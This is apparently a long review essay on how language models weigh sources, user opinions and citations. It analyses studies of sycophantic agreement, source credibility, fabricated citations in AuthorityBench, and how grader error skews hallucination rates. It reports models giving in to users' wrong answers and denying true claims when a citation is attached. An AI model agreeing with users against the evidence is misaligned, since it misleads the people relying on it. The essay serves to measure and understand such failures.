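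The researchers then identified 1,000 of each model's billions of weights, the numbers it learns in training, that produce agreement with the user, and set them to zero. On new questions, this cut the rate at which Llama gave in to the user from 57.4% to 37.5%, while zeroing 1,000 similar weights at random had no effect. Zeroing the identified weights also weakened useful updating, reducing the shift towards a reliable source's correct answer from 6.14 to 2.86.

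When they instead selected weights using only examples of reliable sources, about a third were the same as before. Agreeing with users and using reliable sources therefore seem to rely partly on the same mechanisms. But those mechanisms don't necessarily weigh evidence, since a general tendency to copy answers from the prompt could produce the same overlap. Shapira and colleagues treat Bayes' rule as a standard for judging an update, not as a description of how models work.

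### Confidence and implausible claims

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) directly tested whether a model's confidence matters. The researchers gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, 1,294 questions on drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places. Each question came with a document in which they had changed the answer by a small or large amount. None of the models is current, but the design is still useful.

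One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the original document gave as 30 mg. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. When the document gave 45 mg, the model adopted that value, but when the document gave 3 mg or 300 mg, the model still answered 20 mg. Across the questions, models were less likely to adopt a value the further it was from their own answer, as they should be if they treat the document as evidence of uncertain quality.

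Altering a value did not always make it less plausible. The reference answer for the men's 10,000-metre speed-skating record is 49.45 seconds, apparently with the minutes missing. Multiplying it by ten gives about eight minutes, which is far more believable, and GPT-4o adopted the altered figure.

Models also followed documents less often when they had given their own answer a higher probability. A rise of 10 percentage points in that probability lowered adoption by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the field. This is consistent with models weighing the document as evidence, but the effect is weak. Even in the field with the strongest effect, a model certain of its answer would adopt the document's value only 45 points less often than a model with no confidence in its answer. The effect may look weak partly because these probabilities are a noisy guide to how likely a model is to be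 right.

GPT-4o followed the document 60.8% of the time when its own answer was right and the document was wrong, and Claude Opus did so 31.3% of the time. Both followed the document about 90% of the time when it was right and their own answer was wrong, so they could tell right documents from wrong ones to some extent. Another table gives exactly half the rates for following wrong documents (30.4% for GPT-4o), probably because it divides by twice as many cases.

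Wu and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4% by using its own confidence to choose between its answers with and without the document. They measured confidence in each answer relative to the model's usual confidence in that condition, then kept the answer with the higher relative confidence. However, this also raised the rate at which GPT-4o kept a wrong answer despite a correct document, from 2.1% to 8.5%.

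The standard prompt told models to use the document to answer the question, so models that followed the document were partly obeying the user. In a separate test, GPT-4 followed the document less often when the prompt asked for reasonable judgment than when it demanded strict adherence. With the judgment prompt, GPT-4 also became less likely to follow the document at a sharper rate as its confidence rose. Some apparent deference to documents may therefore come from prompts that ask for it.

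### Invented facts and repeated claims

If a model has no knowledge of a fact, it can judge a claim about it only by the source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) created this situation in *Whose Facts Win?* by inventing people, buildings, events and organizations. They gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed on one detail, such as a person's nationality, and asked which value was correct. They then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed.

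All the models preferred a table with a source to one without. Government agencies had the most influence, followed by newspapers, then individual people and social media users. Models also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. Academic titles had only a weak effect, unlike the medical titles in Mammen and colleagues' experiment. This difference is roughly what we would expect if models weigh a source as evidence, because a physician's title is relevant to a medical question, while a professor has no special knowledge of a stranger's nationality.

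Repetition is much harder to reconcile with that view. Schuster and colleagues used three ways of attributing one table to a government agency and a conflicting table to social media users.

| Support for the social media answer | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from one user | 30 points |
| The same table twice, from two users | 34 points |
| One table, attributed to two users | 6 points |

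A second independent source adds evidence and repetition of the same source does not, but the models responded mainly to how often the table appeared. Repeating a single user's table was enough to make them prefer it to the government's, while naming a second user had little effect unless the table appeared again. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking of sources.

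Most of the models also rarely chose "Can't be answered" when it was an option, even though two unattributed tables provide no way to choose between the answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave that option a probability of 1.5% without sources and 1.8% with them. Qwen2.5-32B gave it 59.4% without sources and 45.8% with them, which is more sensible because a credible source is a reason to answer. The models might have noticed the repetition if they had been able to reason before choosing.

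### Opinions and claimed expertise

Wang, Li and colleagues found in *When Truth Is Overridden*, which first appeared in August 2025, that users' descriptions of their own expertise barely changed how often models agreed with them. The experiment, which Joswin and colleagues discuss, tested seven open models with about 7 billion parameters on MMLU questions. Before each question, the user stated a belief in a randomly chosen wrong answer. The models agreed with that answer 63.7% of the time on average, with individual rates ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

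The researchers conclude that models agree because of the opinion, not the authority of the person who holds it. But when they attributed the beliefs to a third person, described as having beginner, intermediate or advanced knowledge of a subject, the level often did matter. The table shows how often each model agreed with the wrong answer.

| Model | User, beginner | User, advanced | Third person, beginner | Third person, advanced |
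|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.0% | 39.5% | 23.5% | 34.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.7% | 45.8% | 23.9% | 35.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 62.6% | 61.9% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B-Instruct | 77.9% | 77.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |
| OPT-6.7B | 65.0% | 64.3% | 43.1% | 42.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 51.3% | 58.5% | 45.8% | 47.9% |
| Falcon-7B | 91.2% | 88.1% | 77.0% | 70.6% |

In all four instruct models, agreement with the third person was 6 to 11 points higher when that person was advanced rather than a beginner. It rose by only 2 points in Pythia and fell in the other two. Wang and colleagues argue that expertise has no effect because models don't represent it internally. They base this on Llama and Qwen, whose internal states overlap for users of different levels. But this can't be true of expertise in general, because if Llama agrees 11 points more often with an advanced third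 person than with a beginner, it must register the difference somewhere.

Much of the conflict therefore disappears when the expert is someone other than the user, as in the experiments by Mammen and colleagues and by Joswin and colleagues. Rank often had a larger effect in those experiments, perhaps because "board-certified physician" is a clearer credential than this study's general descriptions, such as "a capable in econometrics".

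Even if a user's own claim to expertise deserves little weight, the first-person results don't look like careful weighing of evidence. Llama agreed with self-described beginners 48.7% of the time and with third-person experts only 35.3% of the time. A beginner's guess deserves less weight than an expert's opinion, so this looks more like agreement with the user. Shapira and colleagues found the opposite order, with credible sources moving models more than users did. Newer models may be better at weighing sources, but the wording also differed. The experts in Shapira and colleagues' study stated the answer, while those in the older study only believed it.

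### When a cue makes a model more careful

An untrustworthy source can also be a reason for caution, and Bayes' rule allows for this. Suppose a model is 99% sure of A and thinks there is an 80% chance that a source is reliable, meaning right 90% of the time. Otherwise the source is guessing between the two options. If the source says B, the chance that it is reliable should fall to 46%:

(0.8 × 0.108) / (0.8 × 0.108 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46

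Here 0.108 is the chance that a reliable source would say B, given how unlikely B is. After one implausible statement, the model should trust the source much less, including on other questions.

A model that stops trusting a source may only return to the answer it would have given without it. To hallucinate less than it does at baseline, the model has to do something more, such as abstain or reconsider a mistake. In one example from Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o was asked where Ivan Rybovalov was born and, without a document, wrongly answered Kharkiv. When given a document that said "Simpsonsopolis", it correctly answered Simferopol. The joke name may have given the model a reason to doubt the document, but it also resembles the real name and may have provided a clue.

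The Lancet Digital Health study by Mahmud Omar and colleagues provides better evidence that a cue can prompt caution. Most faulty arguments, including appeals to popularity, made models less likely to accept false medical claims. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, the researchers presented each false claim once in neutral form and ten times, each with a different kind of faulty argument. They recorded whether the model accepted the claim and whether it pointed out the faulty reasoning.

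According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, two of the arguments raised acceptance in the combined results. These were the appeal to authority and the slippery slope, which claims that one step will lead to a chain of bad consequences. The appeal to authority also raised acceptance in the invented clinical cases alone.

A possible explanation is that models have learned which arguments tend to accompany false health claims. "Everyone knows this works" is common in bad advice, so it is a reason to doubt a claim. But real clinical advice often cites a senior doctor or warns that a missed treatment will lead to complications. If so, the same process could make a model more careful after one cue and less careful after another.

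Models also pointed out faulty reasoning more often in the versions with a faulty argument than in the neutral ones. This is weaker evidence of scrutiny than it may seem, because the researchers added no faulty argument to the neutral versions.

Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes the study as covering nine models and more than a million prompts, far fewer than other accounts give. The larger figures may include additional tests, but it is unclear which models the combined results cover.

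Scrutiny of sources does not explain why randomly chosen citations led to more hallucinations than well-matched ones in Mao and colleagues' experiment. But their prompts did not require models to judge whether a statement was true, a task that probably makes models more likely to examine a source.

A model that treats every appeal to popularity as a warning sign may also reject true claims such as "most doctors recommend this vaccine". Khurana and colleagues found suppression on false claims with citations. They also tested true claims, so their experiment can help distinguish better judgment from general suspicion.

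## An experiment that varied domain and citation together

Khurana and colleagues published their benchmark, AuthorityBench, in June 2026. It combines true and false claims with real and fabricated citations in each of four fields.

### How the benchmark works

AuthorityBench contains 110,282 claims, covering law (30,000), medicine (30,000), science (27,358) and general knowledge (22,924). About half are true. Each claim appears once with a real citation and once with a fabricated one, which makes 220,564 prompts, or about 55,000 for each combination of true or false claim and real or fabricated citation. The researchers also tested the claims without citations as a baseline.

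A citation names an author, a year and a journal or other publication. Khurana and colleagues made the fabricated citations by combining surnames from a list of names by country with 480 publications in four tiers of prestige. A prompt of this kind might include the claim that the answer to "What is water falling from the sky called?" is precipitation, according to Okafor and others in the Journal of Weather Studies in 1998. Some of the benchmark's 40 templates put the citation in the middle of the sentence, at the end or in a footnote.

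A citation counts as "real" if the publication exists, even if it doesn't support the claim. The science claims come from school exam questions, while the real science citations come from SciFact, a separate collection built on research papers. The medical claims and citations also come from different collections. Half of all citations are from a different field than the claim, so a claim about anatomy might cite a law review. A careful reader would give many of these citations little weight, whether or not the publication exists.

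A further problem is that Khurana and colleagues took the "real" citations for the general-knowledge claims from the other three fields. They did this because the claims come from Wikipedia articles, which have no structured citation records of this kind.

Three small open models (Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 Mini) were run on the whole dataset. Four others (Gemma 4 31B, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT 5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2) answered a balanced sample of 15,000 prompts. None of the seven is a frontier model of late 2026. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI use the names Haiku and mini for their smaller models. The models refused fewer than 2% of prompts, and another open model, Qwen3-8B, graded the remaining replies.

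### More errors on true claims

Without citations, the overall hallucination rate ranged from about 12% for Gemma 4 31B to 31% for Gemma 3 4B. Fabricated citations raised the rate on true claims in every model. The table orders the models by that increase, in percentage points. The last column shows how fabricated citations changed the rate on false claims, with the exact change where Khurana and colleagues state it.

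| Model | True claims, no citation | True claims, fabricated citation | Reported lift | False claims, no citation | Change on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.83% | 43.76% | 22.29 | 39.89% | −13.85 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.63% | 37.27% | 19.64 | 21.01% | suppression |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.13% | 47.11% | 14.98 | 17.00% | −6.52 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.53% | 22.73% | 10.20 | 11.21% | amplification |
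| Phi-4 Mini | 35.89% | 40.63% | 3.81 | 21.51% | amplification |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.00% | 24.14% | 3.66 | 42.24% | amplification |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.04% | 16.28% | 3.23 | 19.40% | near zero |

Khurana and colleagues interpret the extra errors on true claims as cases where the citation led the model to deny a fact it would otherwise have accepted. That is plausible, but the grader only marked each reply as a hallucination or not, so some of the errors could be replies that accepted the claim and added a false detail.

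Real citations also raised the error rate on true claims in six of the seven models. GPT 5.4 mini's rate rose by 15.57 points with real citations, about four fifths of the 19.64-point rise with fabricated ones. This makes it unlikely that the models were mainly detecting fabrication.

The paper says every model hallucinated most on true claims with fabricated citations, but its own figures show otherwise for two of the seven. Gemma 3 4B hallucinated on 24.14% of true claims with fabricated citations and 42.24% of false claims with no citation. For DeepSeek V3.2, the rates were 16.28% and 19.40%. The published figures better fit a narrower claim, that hallucinations on true claims were most frequent when the citation was fabricated.

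The lift on false claims can be larger than the lift on true ones. The largest reported lift on false claims is 4.57 points. It comes from a test on the full dataset, so it must belong to Gemma 3 4B or Phi-4 Mini, whose reported lifts on true claims are both smaller, at 3.66 and 3.81 points.

The reported lifts also differ slightly from the table. Subtracting the first column from the second gives 4.14 points for Gemma 3 4B instead of 3.66, 22.93 for Llama instead of 22.29, and 4.74 for Phi-4 Mini instead of 3.81. These are the three models that Khurana and colleagues ran on the full dataset, so they probably subtracted a full-dataset baseline from a rate on the sample. The differences are all below one point and don't change the overall result.

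They also conclude that size and capability do not protect a model. Llama, GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 do have larger lifts than the 4-billion-parameter Gemma. But DeepSeek V3.2, which has the largest parameter count they list, has the smallest lift. A comparison of seven models that also differ in maker and training can't establish much about the effect of size.

### Suspicion without better judgment

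Testing both true and false claims lets researchers compare several explanations of how citations affect a model's answers. If citations make a model more likely to accept claims in general, it should make fewer errors on true claims and more on false ones. If citations make it less likely to accept claims, the opposite should happen.

| If a citation makes the model | Errors on true claims | Errors on false claims | Models with this pattern |
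|---|---|---|---|
| accept claims more readily | fall | rise | none |
| doubt claims more readily | rise | fall | Llama 3.1 8B, GPT 5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| judge claims better | fall | fall | none |
| judge claims worse | rise | rise | Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 4 31B, Phi-4 Mini |

The three models in which citations reduced errors on false claims also showed the three largest increases in errors on true claims. A general tendency to reject claims would produce this pattern. Khurana and colleagues describe the reduction as though the citation had prompted closer scrutiny of the claim, but closer scrutiny should not make a model worse at recognising true statements.

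Suppose Claude Haiku 4.5 receives 100 true and 100 false claims. Without citations, it would get about 32 of the true claims and 17 of the false ones wrong, or 49 in total. With fabricated citations, it would get about 47 true and 10 false claims wrong, or 58 in total (the counts don't sum exactly because of rounding). The citations would therefore cause about 15 more errors on true claims and prevent about seven on false ones.

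This calculation assumes that the 6.52-point reduction is relative to Haiku's rate on uncited false claims. Khurana and colleagues sometimes measure lift from that baseline and sometimes from the overall one. The first is more likely here, because under the overall baseline fabricated citations would have lowered Gemma 3 4B's average error rate, and they report that citations raised the average in all seven models.

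That average depends on how many of the claims are true. With the benchmark's even split of true and false claims, fabricated citations raise Haiku's overall rate by about 4 points. If 90% of the claims were true, the increase would be about 13 points, and if fewer than about 30% were true, the citations would lower the overall rate. Most claims that people give a model with a citation are probably true, so the increase in practice could be closer to 13 points.

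The Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both true and false claims. A citation may have distracted them, or they may have deferred to it on some claims and disputed it on others. Deference could explain some of their errors on false claims, but not the overall pattern. DeepSeek V3.2 made slightly more errors on true claims and showed no significant change on false ones.

Khurana and colleagues consider the direction of the effect a property of the model family because both Gemma models showed amplification. Two models are weak evidence for this. Of the six models that showed a clear direction, three showed amplification and three showed the opposite, so two chosen at random would match 40% of the time.

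They also suggest that a model's baseline affects how it responds to citations. Claude Haiku 4.5, Phi-4 Mini and, by a small margin, Gemma 4 31B are "inverted", meaning that they made more errors on true claims than on false ones even without citations. The paper includes GPT 5.4 mini among the inverted models when it discusses how they divide between suppression and amplification, but that model made errors on 21.01% of uncited false claims and 17.63% of uncited true ones, so it isn't inverted.

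Correcting the mistake removes most of the apparent pattern. Of the three inverted models, one shows suppression and two show amplification. Of the other four, two show suppression, one shows amplification and one shows neither. The baseline does not predict the direction of the effect in either group.

### General knowledge and law

The effect varied greatly between fields. When true general-knowledge claims had fabricated citations, the hallucination rate was 77.92% for Llama 3.1 8B, 77.39% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68.90% for GPT 5.4 mini. Across all seven models, the rates ranged from 35% to about 78%. Khurana and colleagues call the whole range "near-ceiling", but that description fits only the highest rates.

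Law had the smallest increases in hallucination rate in every model, and they were often not statistically significant. Medicine and science fell between law and the most affected field, with effects that differed from model to model. In some models, citations appeared to lower the rate in science. Khurana and colleagues attribute several of these differences to floor effects and limited headroom, which depend on each field's baseline rate.

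The paper does not give those baselines, so a rate of 77% can't be turned directly into a lift. They can be estimated, though, because the paper gives some effect sizes as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by their typical spread. For two rates, *p*₁ with the citation and *p*₀ without it, the usual formula is

*d* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / √([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)] / 2)

For Haiku on general knowledge, *p*₁ is 77.39% and *d* is 1.35, which gives a *p*₀ of about 21%. The same calculation gives about 22% for Llama. None of Haiku's published baselines would produce this effect size, so Khurana and colleagues probably used a baseline for general knowledge alone. If so, fabricated citations raised the rate in this field by about 56 percentage points in both models, far more than the 15 and 22 points reported across all four fields.

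General-knowledge claims, which come from Wikipedia, make up 21% of the dataset, so on this estimate they would account for about 12 of Haiku's 15 points of lift. Lift in its other three fields would average only about 4 points. In Llama, general knowledge would account for about half of the lift, and the other fields would average around 13 points. Both estimates depend on the standard formula and on a baseline that covers only true claims. The datasets and evaluation code are public, so other researchers could rerun the models and measure the baselines directly.

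This is the opposite of what we'd expect if specialised fields were always riskier. But the experiment measures how much citations increase errors, and that increase can be small even in a field where models already make many errors. For example, models might make more errors in law than in general knowledge when no citation is given, and still be less easily misled by a citation in law.

Each field has only one dataset, so the gap may also come from the form of the claims. A short general-knowledge statement contains a single fact, which a model can contradict by changing a name or a date. A legal holding with several conditions may be harder to contradict, so a model that would otherwise dispute it might restate it unchanged.

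The citation templates explain less of the gap, because the fields with the largest and smallest lifts use the same templates. Half of the 40 templates are for claims in the form "The answer to [question] is [answer]", which covers science and medicine. The other half are for general knowledge and law, the two fields that differ most in lift. The templates could still affect comparisons between either of these two fields and science or medicine.

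The placement of a citation considerably affected the error rate, with a gap of 4 to 17 points between the best and worst formats, depending on the model. Opening with "According to" and the source produced the highest or second-highest error rate in five of the seven models, while giving only an author and year produced the lowest in six. Footnotes slightly lowered the rate in Gemma 3 4B but raised it by more than 5 points in Phi-4 Mini.

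Academic citations may also look stranger in general knowledge than in the other fields. A research paper is an odd source for who starred in a film, which could make a model suspicious. Half of the fabricated citations in general knowledge come from law, medicine or science, which would add to the effect. But those citations can't explain the whole result. Even if Llama had made errors on every claim with one of them, it would need an error rate of at least 56% on the rest to average 77.92%.

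The 77.92% rate comes from claims with fabricated citations, so the borrowed "real" citations don't affect it either, although the paper mentions them as a caveat to its general-knowledge range. They matter when comparing real with fabricated citations in general knowledge, because both groups contain citations unrelated to the claim.

A fairer test would use facts from all four fields, written in the same short form. A legal claim could state that the Supreme Court decided a certain case in 1966, and a general-knowledge claim that a certain film came out that year. If fabricated citations caused as many errors in law as in general knowledge, the original gap probably came from the datasets. If law remained much less affected, the subject would be a better explanation.

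### Citations from another field

Citations from a different field than the claim usually led to more errors than citations from the same field. Mao and colleagues had similarly found that randomly paired citations increased hallucinations more than citations matched by topic. The two studies used different models, so their results modestly support the idea that a poor match between claim and source causes some of the errors.

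The results were clearest for legal claims. All seven models made more errors on these claims when the citations came from other fields than when they were legal, and the difference was significant in five. DeepSeek V3.2 hallucinated on 6.99% of legal claims with legal citations and 35.69% with citations from other fields. The gap was 11.33 percentage points for Gemma 4 31B and 5.39 for Llama 3.1 8B. Haiku's rates barely differed between the two.

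DeepSeek's gap of nearly 29 points is hard to interpret without its error rate on uncited legal claims. If that rate was close to 7%, citations from other fields greatly increased errors and legal citations did not. If it was close to 36%, legal citations prevented most of the errors and citations from other fields had no effect. Only the first case would show that mismatched citations disrupt the model.

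The two rates also fit poorly with the paper's account of law as a field with low baselines and little effect from citations. If each rate applied to half of the legal prompts, DeepSeek's average on cited legal claims would be about 21%, higher than its average of about 18% on all claims with fabricated citations. The 35.69% may come only from the most disruptive of the other three fields, in which case the average over all of them would be lower.

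They suggest that legal citations have a distinctive style, with case names and abbreviated titles of law reports, which makes the model demand stronger evidence. This explanation could apply to the real legal citations, which they took from court texts. It applies less well to the fabricated ones, which combine an author's surname with a law journal. If the model demanded stronger evidence, it should also make more errors on true claims and fewer on false ones, but the reported gaps don't separate these two kinds of error.

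### Journal prestige and personal rank

The prestige of the journal in a made-up citation had almost no effect on the hallucination rate. Khurana and colleagues sorted publications into four tiers, using the SCImago rankings for science and medicine, a ranking of law journals, and their own list for general knowledge. The tiers with the highest and lowest rates differed by 0.53 to 3.68 points, depending on the model. The rate did not rise or fall steadily with prestige in any of the seven models.

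The full dataset was large enough to detect a fairly small difference. Each tier has about 27,600 prompts with fabricated citations, so the margin of error for models that ran on all of them is around half a percentage point. The smaller sample is much noisier. For example, Haiku's rates on general knowledge differed by 7.84 points between tiers, but with only about 390 prompts per tier, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 5 points.

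The region that an author's surname suggested also made little difference, with gaps of 0.7 to 1.9 points on the full dataset. Older citations tended to cause more errors than recent ones, but by no more than 2 points.

The result for prestige seems to conflict with Mammen and colleagues' finding on personal rank, that a physician misled models far more than a student did. The medical material probably doesn't explain the difference, since both studies used questions from MedMCQA. But the researchers summarised the two studies' results differently, which may have hidden an effect of prestige.

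Mammen and colleagues reported right and wrong endorsements separately, but Khurana and colleagues appear to combine true and false claims when they compare tiers of prestige. If citing a prestigious journal made a model more likely to accept any claim, the model would make fewer errors on true claims and more on false ones. With equal numbers of each, the two changes would largely cancel out. The endorsements of MedQA answers show how this could happen. The table gives the change in Gemma-2-9B's accuracy, in percentage points, and an average that weights right and wrong endorsements equally.

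| Endorser | Right answer endorsed | Wrong answer endorsed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year student | −8.3 | +2.4 | −3.0 |
| Third-year student | +1.0 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| Chief resident | +6.7 | −3.8 | +1.5 |
| Board-certified physician | +27.3 | −22.5 | +2.4 |

Replacing the first-year student with the physician changes accuracy by 36 points when the answer is right and by 25 points when it is wrong. These changes go in opposite directions, so the average changes by only about 5 points. If journal prestige had half as much influence as rank, the averaged rates would differ by less than 3 points, which is within the range that Khurana and colleagues report. Their result is therefore good evidence that prestige doesn't change the overall number of errors, but weaker evidence that models ignore it. Separate results for true and false claims would show whether they do.

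The choice of models may also explain part of the difference. Both experiments included Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy on MedQA changed little when someone endorsed a wrong answer, rising 4.2 points for a first-year student and falling 4.5 points for a physician. But rank made a large difference when the endorsed answer was right. A physician's endorsement raised the model's accuracy by 62.6 points, while a chief resident's raised it by 2.6.

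Small models might also fail to recognise which journals are prestigious, especially among 480 publications in four fields. The name of a law review doesn't convey expertise by itself the way the title "board-certified physician" does. This can't be the whole explanation, because models respond to publication venues in other tasks. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, gave models ten computer-science papers at a time and asked which best addressed a research question. They kept the titles and abstracts the same and changed details that convey status, such as the venue, the citation count and the authors' affiliations.

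In a pilot with three small models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the venue accounted for about 35% of the combined influence of five such signals, the largest share, and the authors' affiliations for only 3%. These shares don't show how often the venue changed a recommendation. In the main experiment, with eight models, Jinadu and colleagues swapped the details of high- and low-status papers, and the recommendation changed 39% of the time. The models ran on default settings, which usually involve some randomness, so a few of the changes might have occurred without the swap.

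Journal prestige also affected how models rated academic candidates in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), with 5.7 times as much influence as institutional prestige. The study compared Nature with a little-known open-access journal, so a comparison of middling journals would probably give a smaller ratio.

Both tasks give models a reason to consider prestige. Leading venues have strict reviewers, so publication in one is some evidence of a paper's quality or a researcher's ability. It is much weaker evidence about whether water falling from the sky is called precipitation, which a model can judge without any source. Jinadu and colleagues also showed ten papers side by side, which makes their differences in status obvious, while AuthorityBench gives one citation at a time.

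AuthorityBench also covers a narrower range of sources than the study by Schuster and colleagues, which found that models preferred government agencies to social media users. A leading journal and a minor one are both academic publications, and a model may respond mainly to the academic form of the citation. If so, citing a social media post could have a different effect from citing any journal, but none of the 40 templates uses a source of that kind.

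The people in Mammen and colleagues' study also gave an opinion on the exact question the model had to answer, and did so at the end of the prompt, where a claim tends to have more influence. A citation in AuthorityBench may appear at the start or middle of a sentence or in a footnote. A direct comparison would use the same medical question and put each endorsement in the same place. A physician, a student, a leading journal and a minor journal would each support a right answer in one prompt and a wrong answer in another.

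## How grading decides what is counted as a false answer

In AuthorityBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 hallucinated on 32.13% of true claims that had no citation, but on only 17.00% of false ones. The higher rate on true claims is puzzling because those prompts contained nothing misleading, and it seems unlikely that the model denied nearly a third of the claims. Some of the replies counted as hallucinations may contain no false statement.

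Khurana and colleagues had a grader label each reply only as a hallucination or not. But the models were replying to claims rather than questions, so they could respond in many ways. The table shows invented examples of replies to the true claim that water falling from the sky is called precipitation.

| Reply | Is it a false answer? |
|---|---|
| "No, it is called condensation." | Yes, it denies a fact |
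| "Yes, and it only ever falls as rain." | Yes, it accepts the fact but adds a false detail |
| "That may be right, but I'm not certain." | No, it expresses uncertainty |
| "What would you like to know about precipitation?" | No, it asks for context, which is an abstention |
| "I can't find the article you cite." | No, if the article doesn't exist |

Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 lead authors of hallucination papers. Of these, 23 said that expressed uncertainty should be kept separate from hallucination, but only four said their own work had done so.

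Graders can also give the same noncommittal reply opposite labels depending on whether the claim is true. They may call a request for context a hallucination when the claim is true, because the reply fails to confirm it, but will probably pass the same request when the claim is false, because the reply doesn't endorse it. A model that often asked for context would therefore score worse on true claims than on false ones, as Haiku did.

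This could also explain part of the effect of citations. If a fabricated citation led Haiku to say that it couldn't find the source, its measured hallucination rate could rise on true claims and fall on false ones, even if it never denied a fact. Khurana and colleagues found this rise and fall in Haiku's rates. Labeling denials, false details, doubts and requests for context separately would show how much of the change comes from denials.

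### The graders of AuthorityBench and FalseCite

Khurana and colleagues gave their grader, Qwen3-8B, the correct label for each claim and details of the citation. It therefore only had to check whether the reply agreed with the label, which required little knowledge of law or medicine. It couldn't look up whether a source existed or supported the claim.

To check the grading, two researchers labeled 1,500 outputs, with the prompt and the correct label in front of them. Khurana and colleagues report 90.7% agreement and a Cohen's kappa of 0.83. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

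*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of outputs on which two raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. With two possible labels and 90.7% agreement, kappa can't be higher than about 0.82. The two figures therefore probably describe different comparisons, perhaps one between the two researchers and one between the researchers and the grader. It is unclear which figure belongs to which comparison, and neither shows whether the grader mostly missed hallucinations or flagged outputs that contained none.

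Mao and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the grader for FalseCite. When they tested it on HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucinated and non-hallucinated replies, it was right 75.2% of the time. It had no internet access, so they told it to base its grade on the claim when it couldn't verify a citation.

GPT-4.1, the grader, didn't always catch false claims. In one reply, Mistral-7B repeated the claim that, according to The Wall Street Journal, the Golden State Warriors play only in California. This is false because the basketball team also plays away games, but GPT-4.1 accepted it because the home games are in California. Mao and colleagues attribute the error to the plausible citation, though the grader's explanation doesn't mention it. In another example, GPT-4.1 marked a reply with an implausible citation as a hallucination. If the plausibility of citations generally influenced the grading, that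 could help explain why measured hallucination rates were higher with random citations than with matched ones.

GPT-4.1 also comes from the same company as GPT-4o-mini, one of the models it graded. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, warns that graders can miss errors made by models from their own family, because both may have the same knowledge gaps. GPT-4.1 was never unsure about GPT-4o-mini's replies, but it was unsure about 6% to 14% of Mistral-7B's. GPT-4o-mini may write clearer replies, but if GPT-4.1 graded it leniently, GPT-4o-mini's baseline hallucination rate would look too low.

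### Raters who agree on the wrong label

Human raters can make the same mistake. In Sadi and colleagues' comparison of complete and incomplete questions, two raters agreed on 92.5% of the 120 factual replies they both scored, with a kappa of 0.853. But 19 of those replies were requests for missing information, and both raters marked all 19 as incorrect answers, although the scoring rules counted such requests as abstentions.

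Sadi and colleagues then reviewed, with help from an AI system, all 468 factual replies that contained a request or refusal. They relabeled 247 of them as abstentions and kept the original label if the reply also offered an answer. 238 of the relabeled replies were to incomplete questions and nine were to complete ones.

The correction greatly reduced one of the study's main effects. Afterward, 39.1% of attempted answers to complete questions were wrong, compared with 52.0% for incomplete questions, a gap of about 13 points. If all 247 replies had counted as wrong answers, the rates would have been about 40% and 68%, a gap of 28 points. The original gap was probably slightly smaller than that, because the raters had marked a few of these replies as correct. Even so, roughly half of the apparent effect came from the raters making the same scoring mistake.

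The kappa of 0.83 for AuthorityBench therefore doesn't rule out a similar mistake, because the researchers and the grader could all have treated a request for context as a denial.

In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026), two large models classified errors in a smaller model's reasoning. The most common type of factual hallucination made up 22.76% of examples according to one grader and 21.00% according to the other. Changing the grader therefore doesn't always change the result much, but both graders could still be wrong about the same replies.

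*Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of invented code, reports its grader's errors in more detail. The researchers labeled 138 replies themselves without seeing the grader's labels, then re-examined every disagreement. The grader had found 93% of the hallucinations, and 89% of the replies it marked as hallucinations were hallucinations. Most disagreements involved replies that used a real software package but invented one of its functions. The reported results use the human labels for those 138 replies.

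### How grader error changes a rate

Two properties of a grader determine how far a measured rate differs from the true one. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinations that the grader marks as such. Specificity is the share of other replies that it correctly passes. If *h* is the true hallucination rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, the measured rate is

*Se* × *h* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *h*)

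Suppose a grader correctly classifies 90% of hallucinations and 90% of other replies, and a model hallucinates in 120 of 1,000 replies. The grader marks 108 of the 120 hallucinations as false and wrongly marks 88 of the 880 other replies, so it reports a hallucination rate of 19.6%. If a change to the model cuts the hallucinations to 20, the grader marks 18 of them and 98 of the 980 other replies, and reports 11.6%. The true rate has fallen by 83%, from 12% to 2%, but the measured rate has fallen by only 41%.

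The same formula can be written as

(1 − *Sp*) + (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) × *h*

The grader's errors therefore multiply any change in *h* by *Se* + *Sp* − 1, which is 0.8 here, so a 10-point fall appears as an 8-point fall. The relative reduction shrinks much more because false alarms make up most of the reported hallucinations after the change.

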